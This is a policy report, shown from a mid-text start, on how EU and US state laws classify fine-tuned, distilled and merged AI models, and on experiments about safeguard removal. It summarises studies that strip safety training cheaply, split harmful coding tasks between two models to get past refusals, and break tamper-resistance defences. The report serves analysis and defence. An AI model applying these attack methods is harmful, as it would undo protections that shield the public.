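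The order also does not specify whether a new version needs a fresh review. The sensible reading is that a newly trained model such as Fable 5.1 does, since an assessment of Fable 5 cannot establish what its successor can do. Whether Fable 5 needs another review when it gets a new classifier depends on what the government tests. If it tests the underlying model, the earlier result still holds, but if it tests the public product, any change to the safeguards could alter the result. The order is less likely to cover derivatives made by customers, because its framework is for developers and applies before release, while a customer may fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools months later.

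Anthropic's commitments fill part of this gap for its own models. The company promised early access when a model materially advances the frontier, and promised to share safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks. It did not say how large an advance has to be or who decides. If Anthropic compared each new version only with the one before, a series of small upgrades could add up to a large gain without triggering the promise. Comparing each version with the last one the government tested would measure the total gain.

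## EU and US state laws on when a changed model counts as a new one

Lawmakers in the EU and several US states have had to decide when a changed AI model needs fresh scrutiny and who is responsible for it, questions that President Trump's executive order left open. Their laws require developers to document models, assess risks and report serious incidents. They are not export controls, so nobody needs a licence under them to send a model abroad. But they contain explicit tests for derivatives, which determine whether the original developer or the modifier is responsible for the modified model.

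### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Broadly, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

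Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and protecting it from theft. (The export rules set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.)

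Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 10^25, so a company that fine-tunes the model with 9 × 10^24 operations does not become a provider. If the company does not know the original figure and can't estimate it, it has to use a fallback:

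- For a model with systemic risk, such as this one, the fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A company that fine-tunes this model with 5 × 10^24 operations therefore becomes a provider only if the developer has kept the model's training compute secret and the company can't estimate it. Even a disclosed figure is approximate, since the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. If the developer reports 3 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25, and a third of it could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

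The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. A new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

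### Changes that stay below a third

Suppose two companies modify the model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations. The first adds 30% of the original compute. The second also adds 30% if it measures against the original 3 × 10^25, or 23% if it measures against the 3.9 × 10^25 used to produce the model it received. Neither is a provider, although together they have added 60% of the original compute.

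The guidelines have no rule for adding up changes made by different companies, whereas BIS now adds up the computing power of linked data centres. If each company may measure from the model it received, the allowance grows with each change. Three companies that each add just under a third would raise the total from 3 × 10^25 to about 7.1 × 10^25 (3 × (4/3)³ ≈ 7.1). If one company made both changes, the Commission could reasonably treat them as a single modification of 1.8 × 10^25, though the guidelines don't cover that case either.

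A model can also enter the systemic-risk class without gaining a new provider. If the original took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the addition is 31% of the original compute, below the one-third figure for a new provider. It is unclear who should notify the Commission in that case. The one-third figure is only indicative, so officials could still decide that the change was significant enough to create a new provider.

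For merged models, the compute counted towards the 10^25 threshold includes the training of all the weights that went into the merge. But averaging two models takes almost no computation, so the person who does it may fall far below the one-third threshold for modifications, unless the second model's training counts as part of the modification.

The count for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train its parent. It includes the compute used to generate the parent's answers if those answers are not public, even for answers the developer discards. A small model trained from scratch with 10^24 operations would reach 10^25 only if generating its training data took another 9 × 10^24. Under the old US entry on model weights, the compute used to generate answers appeared not to count.

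### Changes by the original developer

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. The Commission regards a model as the same one whatever its provider does to it after the main training run. The provider can't avoid its duties by renaming the model, and it must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. It must decide for itself when an upgrade calls for a full reassessment.

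A provider can ask the Commission to remove a model from the systemic-risk class by showing that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because the underlying risk remains. So Claude Fable 5's classifiers could not have been grounds for placing it in a lower class than Mythos 5.

If the Commission grants such a request, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially. Unlike a weakened strain's exclusion, the decision does not lapse automatically and stays in force until the Commission reverses it.

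### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

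The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, has relied mainly on technical talks with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expected to continue these talks after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. Because the talks are private, outsiders have little evidence of how officials apply the one-third test.

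The test itself does not appear to have changed. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the Commission published the existing ones on 18 July 2025.

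### Why the Commission counts compute

The Commission decided it could not list every capability that makes a model general-purpose. It uses training compute as a criterion. This combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can usually estimate. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said companies should find the criterion fairly easy to apply. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and it may use benchmarks in future.

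A change that takes little compute can matter more than one that takes a lot. For example, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations by the usual formula. If the model originally took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that is one five-millionth of the original compute. If the fine-tuning stops the model from refusing dangerous requests, a licensor should care about it far more than about 10^25 operations spent improving the model's Portuguese. Connecting the model to laboratory software would add nothing to the count of training operations.

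The European Commission's test has a different purpose from an export tier. It decides who must write documentation and assess risks, and a test that covered every fine-tune would put those duties on many small firms. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. A high threshold makes sense for assigning these duties, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model has become more dangerous.

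### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's legislature took a different approach in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It applied to "covered models", which had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also defined a "covered model derivative", which could be any of the following:

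- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy changed after training by some means other than fine-tuning, such as adding tools or removing safeguards;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

A model fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, would have been a covered model in its own right, and whoever fine-tuned it would have become its developer. That threshold was 30% of the original compute for a parent model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third threshold, but only 3% for a parent trained with 10^27. A state agency would have updated the compute figures from 2027.

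The third item on the list seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it required even the smaller fine-tune to cost more than $10 million before it counted as a derivative. Read literally, the bill treated a model fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a derivative nor a new covered model, unless someone had also combined it with other software. The blogger Zvi gave a more sensible reading in *Guide to SB 1047*, that a fine-tune remained a derivative until it reached 3 × 10^25 operations.

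The bill made the original developer responsible for much of what others might do with its model. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards to stop the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its test procedure had to address changes made after training, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. An earlier version expressly counted hazardous capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Other duties, such as being able to shut a model down, covered only derivatives that the developer controlled.

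After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose recommendations guided the drafting of a new law, SB 53, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. He signed it on 29 September 2025. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no category for derivatives. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 1.5 × 10^25 therefore has a "frontier model" of 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

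The California Legislature recognised the limits of this approach in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it implements the law.

### New York's clause on distillation

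As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own computing cost was above $5 million.

This clause would have covered models that a compute threshold misses, but it had several gaps. It applied only if the smaller model had capabilities similar or equivalent to those of the larger one, so a model that copied only the larger model's skill in chemistry might not have been covered. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. It also covered only the first generation, because a model distilled from a distilled model did not have the required kind of parent model.

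The $5 million cost floor also excluded small models. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak 16-bit speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. A distilled model trained with 10^24 operations would cost about $1.1 million.

Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that the floor was too low, giving the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for disasters. But the first text imposed duties only on "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so this start-up would have been exempt. That limit also weakened the clause as a control on distillation, because the clause would have covered a large company's own small models but not a small company's copy of a rival's large one.

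The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), omits the clause, so a distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations on its own. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes a wider replacement of New York's text with California's, so legislators may have dropped the clause more to match California's law than because of a judgement about distillation. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

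### Who answers for a changed model

New York's final act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 test. California's definition is nearly identical, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The natural reading is that only a developer's own compute counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither company would be a frontier developer because neither has used that much itself. A single company that did all the training would be a frontier developer.

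The three approaches lead to different results when another company fine-tunes a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. In the table, the three largest changes are each assumed to cost more than $10 million.

| Operations added | Share of the original | New duties for the modifier under the EU test? | Under SB 1047 (vetoed)? | Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
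| 10^20 | Less than a millionth | No | No | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | 27% | No | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the state laws, even a large modifier has no duties until it has used as much compute as a frontier developer would. But a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of its own frontier model. New York's law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer can therefore choose a test that suits its models, including one based on capabilities, but it has a reason to choose one that rarely requires a report.

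No modifier takes on duties for the smallest change in the table, although that change could be the one that removes the model's safeguards. How much the original developer has to anticipate therefore matters. SB 1047 was the most demanding on this point, at least if the $50,000 fine-tune counted as a derivative. The Commission justifies its one-third test partly by saying that an original provider can't foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that the provider should consider the effects of smaller ones. The state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models. New York's act defines deployment to include letting others modify a model, but it doesn't separately require developers to test derivatives.

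There is a good case for making the original developer responsible for cheap changes. The developer can fine-tune the model before release to see what others could do, whereas someone who spends $500 on fine-tuning probably can't afford a serious test for biological weapons risk. The case is weaker when a modifier adds capabilities from data the developer never had, or merges the model with one that didn't exist when the developer released its own. Developers of open-weight models can't control downloaded copies, so they can meet this responsibility only by testing thoroughly before release or by withholding the weights.

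## What experiments show about AI models changed or combined after review

Experiments show that the compute used to modify a model, which is what most laws on modified models measure, is a poor guide to the modification's effect. Researchers have undone one large model's safety training with less than $200 of computing. OpenAI, acting as an attacker with a seven-figure budget, barely improved its own model's hacking ability.

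### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, as dangerous as it could before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps a million dollars or more of computing, who could train the finished model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

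The team made three altered versions. One refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The team trained the second on biology tasks with a web browser and the third on hacking exercises with a terminal. It compared the altered versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" on its scale of dangerous capabilities. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

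The biology version improved most where the released model had refused to answer. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero, while the biology version beat the expert baseline of 20%. It still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. Compared with a version of o3 that did not refuse, it scored one point higher on one of four internal tests and lower on the others. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

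Training on 264 hacking exercises achieved much less. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the released model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them.

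According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered versions had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same extra training. But the absolute scores may be too low, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Each release could be slightly more capable than the last until one reached High, without any single release looking like a large step.

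The scores are also out of date. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so a comparison with o3 does little to help classify a later model. The method is still useful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by the capabilities a well-resourced user could give it through fine-tuning. A licensor following that advice would use the biology version's score on the questions about biological threats rather than the released model's zero.

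### What it costs to remove safeguards

The $200 figure comes from Lermen and colleagues' work on Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as reported in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a case that cost less than $0.20 and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private is therefore not enough if customers can fine-tune the model.

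Newer models have not resisted tampering much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an altered model only if it lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could raise every model's score above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but a smaller trial on larger ones gave similar results, with Qwen3-32B reaching 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

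The 10% condition excludes models that have stopped refusing harmful requests but have also lost much of their capability. Without this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored only 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. A licensor that checked only for refusals would put that version in a high tier, even though it could no longer do much.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore make it less safe without intending to. The rule for weakened organisms would suit this case because it does not depend on the scientist's intent.

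These scores mainly measure how readily a model helps, and removing refusals does not add knowledge or skills. A licensor that has already rated the parent model with its safeguards removed therefore has little reason to rate the new version higher.

### Added tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five ways to improve a model after its initial training: tools, better prompts, programs that organise the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and new training data. It expresses each gain as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

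If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is improved on some task by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would improve it, it will do that task about as well as a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The second model exceeds the 10^26 threshold that several governments have used, but the first model's training compute is still far below it.

Those multiples date from a time when teaching a model to use a web browser counted as an improvement in itself. Developers now do much of this work before release, which leaves less for others to add. In the hacking exercises of the more recent gpt-oss tests, the altered model did not try to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Other ways of improving its performance, such as having it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. In biology, though,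 the browser was one of the main sources of improvement.

The gain from tools depends on the task and on what the developer has already built in, so a licensor can't allow for it by multiplying every model's training compute by five. Someone has to test the model with the tools that users are likely to connect.

### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. OpenAI tried this on a small scale in its hacking tests, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve. The solutions came from fewer than 264 exercises, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training, so a larger effort or a weaker student might have given a different result. The experiment does not show how much capability a student gains per unit of compute, which a licensor would need to know to classify students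 from their training records.

A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, and began answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

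Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, student models trained in other ways may not inherit such traits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) offers early evidence that a trait planted in one model is unlikely to grow stronger as later models learn from earlier ones.

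The experiment shows that a licensor can't rule out inherited behaviour by searching the training data for suspicious text. It does not show that number sequences could pass on a chemical recipe, since knowledge of chemistry is very different from a fondness for cats.

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who suppressed an ability in a teacher model and then trained a new model, the student, from scratch on the teacher's outputs. The student performed about as well as a model trained only on harmless data. The teacher may still have had traces of the ability in its weights, but the student never received those weights. A rule that put every student in its teacher's tier would classify this student too high.

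### Safe models used together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether two models could together complete a harmful task that neither would or could complete alone. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies, and divided the work so that they never had to bypass the capable model's safeguards. One task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The figures below show how often each pair succeeded across 300 cases. "Alone" shows how often the weaker model succeeded by itself, using the better of two methods.

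| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus never succeeded alone, and Haiku's success rate was at most 3%. The separate success rates of Opus and Llama 2 70B add up to 3.3%, about a thirteenth of the rate they achieved together.

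Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model improved. There were exceptions, which would make the result harder for a licensor to predict. The 13-billion-parameter Llama did worse in combination than the 7-billion one, and Mixtral did slightly worse with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, than alone. Haiku helped Llama 2 70B almost as much as Opus, the most capable model, did, so restricting only Opus would have prevented little of the misuse.

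The experiment has weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions, GPT-4 judged the answers in place of security experts, and all the models are now old. But grading errors cannot easily explain a jump as large as the one from about 3% to 43%. The researchers also regard their figures as a lower bound because they did not try more elaborate ways of combining models, such as letting a weaker model work as an agent that repeatedly calls a stronger one.

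Researchers recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could be combined with it for misuse. A model's tier could therefore become wrong when another company releases a new model, even though nobody has altered the original. The developer of the more capable model in a combination would catch only some of this misuse through monitoring, since each request to that model may look harmless.

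The models in this study only exchanged text and images, so the results do not show what merging their weights would do.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

If safeguards are easy to remove, a developer might try to build a parent model whose derivatives stay weak. Most attempts apply extra training to a finished model. Sometimes this training is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and sometimes it is meant to make the model's general ability collapse if someone teaches it such behaviour.

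Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six of these defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then attacked each defended model at three settings, for longer than the defences' designers usually had. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. After attacks at the highest setting, the six defended copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and an undefended copy scored 0.528.

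A defence meant to destroy the model's usefulness did little better. Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its average score on general tests fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

One defence, VAA, did work on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But it lowered the model's score on the general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. On another model, Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 under the same defence before falling back, and general ability dropped sharply.

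According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defences failed because the developer has to choose one before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Each defence is designed to protect against a limited attack, but nothing holds the attacker to that limit after release.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different set of attacks. A defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. After careful tuning, another defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under a much weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Every full-strength attack on the tuned defences still brought the harmfulness score to at least 0.82.

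### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data. Nobody can then extract that material from the model, although they can still try to teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of them, they removed documents that contained several terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss on general tests. On one version of a biology test used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

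The researchers compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material:

| Test | Filtered model | Circuit Breaking | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps of further training on related biology text | Held | Gave way much sooner | Held |
| Further training on harmless text | Held | Gave way quickly | Not the main comparison |
| The answer supplied in a document with the question | Failed | Held | Held |
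| Biology training and a supplied document | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failure with supplied documents matters because many users connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if harmful material is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for material that is easy to find but hard to understand, since language models are good at explaining difficult text.

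A developer that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by offering everyone a filtered model and connecting only vetted users to a database of the missing knowledge. One set of weights would then provide two levels of access, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the public version would not depend on classifiers to hide what the model knows.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge that customers also want. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist later attempts to make them produce it. Light filtering may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability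 trained without that cut.

Rathi and Radford filtered out single words and parts of words instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents only weakened it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. On multiple-choice tests, the model trained with words removed did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions and was not noticeably worse in other subjects.

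That factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned in its original training. It does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much effort to teach it medicine afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that effort directly, and added a step of their own. While training a model on filtered data, they regularly used some of the removed documents to push it away from predicting medical text well. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

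| How the developer limited medical knowledge | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with removing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Removing single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

Suppression helped more as the models grew. At 113 million parameters, it increased the attacker's work only about threefold. The model lost little general ability, though it got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

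The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model was trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model had lost its lead over the token-filtered one on medical questions.

These figures seem to conflict with the results for the *Deep Ignorance* models, which withstood 305 million tokens. This may be partly because the teams measured different things. A model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and so get better at predicting their text, long before it learns enough facts to answer exam questions. The models also differed in size and subject. A licensor comparing claims of tamper resistance would need to know which kind of recovery each developer measured.

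Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data comes closer than any other method to meeting the standard for releasing a weakened SARS virus from export controls, because a developer can document what it removed and an inspector with access to the data can check. But the evidence that the dangerous ability does not return is much weaker for models than for the virus, because the tests so far have used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

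### What a failed attack can establish

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that other forms of tampering would probably elicit more capability from their models.

Later tests have often contradicted claims that a defence resists further training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When outside researchers tested the best defences, they resisted only several hundred steps. Zloczower and colleagues describe another case, in which Qi and colleagues overturned the published conclusions about two defences by changing details such as the random seed or the training software.

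The attacks in these studies are also small by legal standards. The 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack are about 0.055% of the 550 billion used to train the models. Under the EU's one-third test, a company could train such a model for about 600 times as long as the attack did without becoming its provider. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so computing power was not what stopped the researchers from going further. They think good data would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, and note that the biology dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such data affects the result.

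The *2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, licensors can't give successful and failed attacks equal weight. If testers turn a model into something dangerous, the licensor knows that others could do the same and can move the parent model to a higher tier. A failed attempt shows only that the model stayed below the limit against attackers with a stated budget, using the methods available on a particular date. OpenAI's finding on gpt-oss is limited in this way.

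If a model stays on its developer's servers, the licensor could let such a finding expire and order a new test when better methods appear. That correction is not possible with open weights, because people who have already downloaded them can apply newer methods to the same file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. None of these experiments establishes how much lower that level should be.

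## Whether a licensor can trace a derivative and measure what it can do

To put a derivative in the right tier, a licensor usually needs to know which model it came from and what it can do. Statistical tests can identify the parent with little computation if the derivative contains the parent's weights, but they do much worse with distilled models. Capability is harder to establish because the same model can score very differently depending on the software around it and how the tester counts the results.

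### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. Reordering the units does not change the model's answers if their connections move with them. Training starts from random connection strengths, so when two developers train models separately, unit 500 in one has no special resemblance to unit 500 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the connection strengths but leaves the units in the same order, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 500 in its parent.

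Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test. The tester measures how similar two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If k of n shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the original is, then:

p = (1 + k) ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 shuffles and k = 0, p is 0.01, so two separately trained models would produce such a result only once in 100 tests. A faster version can produce far smaller values of p. It matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matches fall in the same positions.

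Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests detected all 69 related pairs and did not wrongly link two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was trained on. The EU normally treats a modifier as a new provider once the modification uses more than one-third of the original compute, so a company could take on a provider's duties while the model's origin remained easy to prove.

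Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units before publishing it, which defeats the basic tests. A more robust test first matches up the units of the two models, using two sets of numbers that any shuffle must reorder in the same way. It linked a derivative to its parent even after the researchers had retrained one of the derivative's layers from scratch. Its results behaved like probabilities across the 141 unrelated pairs, though they are not exact probabilities.

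The robust test can also show which layers of a small model came from a larger one. Under the old US entry on model weights, a small model cut out of a controlled parent and one trained from scratch on the parent's answers could get opposite classifications. A licensor with both models' weights could use the test to tell how the small model was made, even without training records.

### Scanning models on a public hub

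*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that applies several published tests of model weights to models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that may hold 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. A scan takes about two minutes and needs no specialised chips. On a small benchmark, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives, and none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above its reporting threshold of 0.9.

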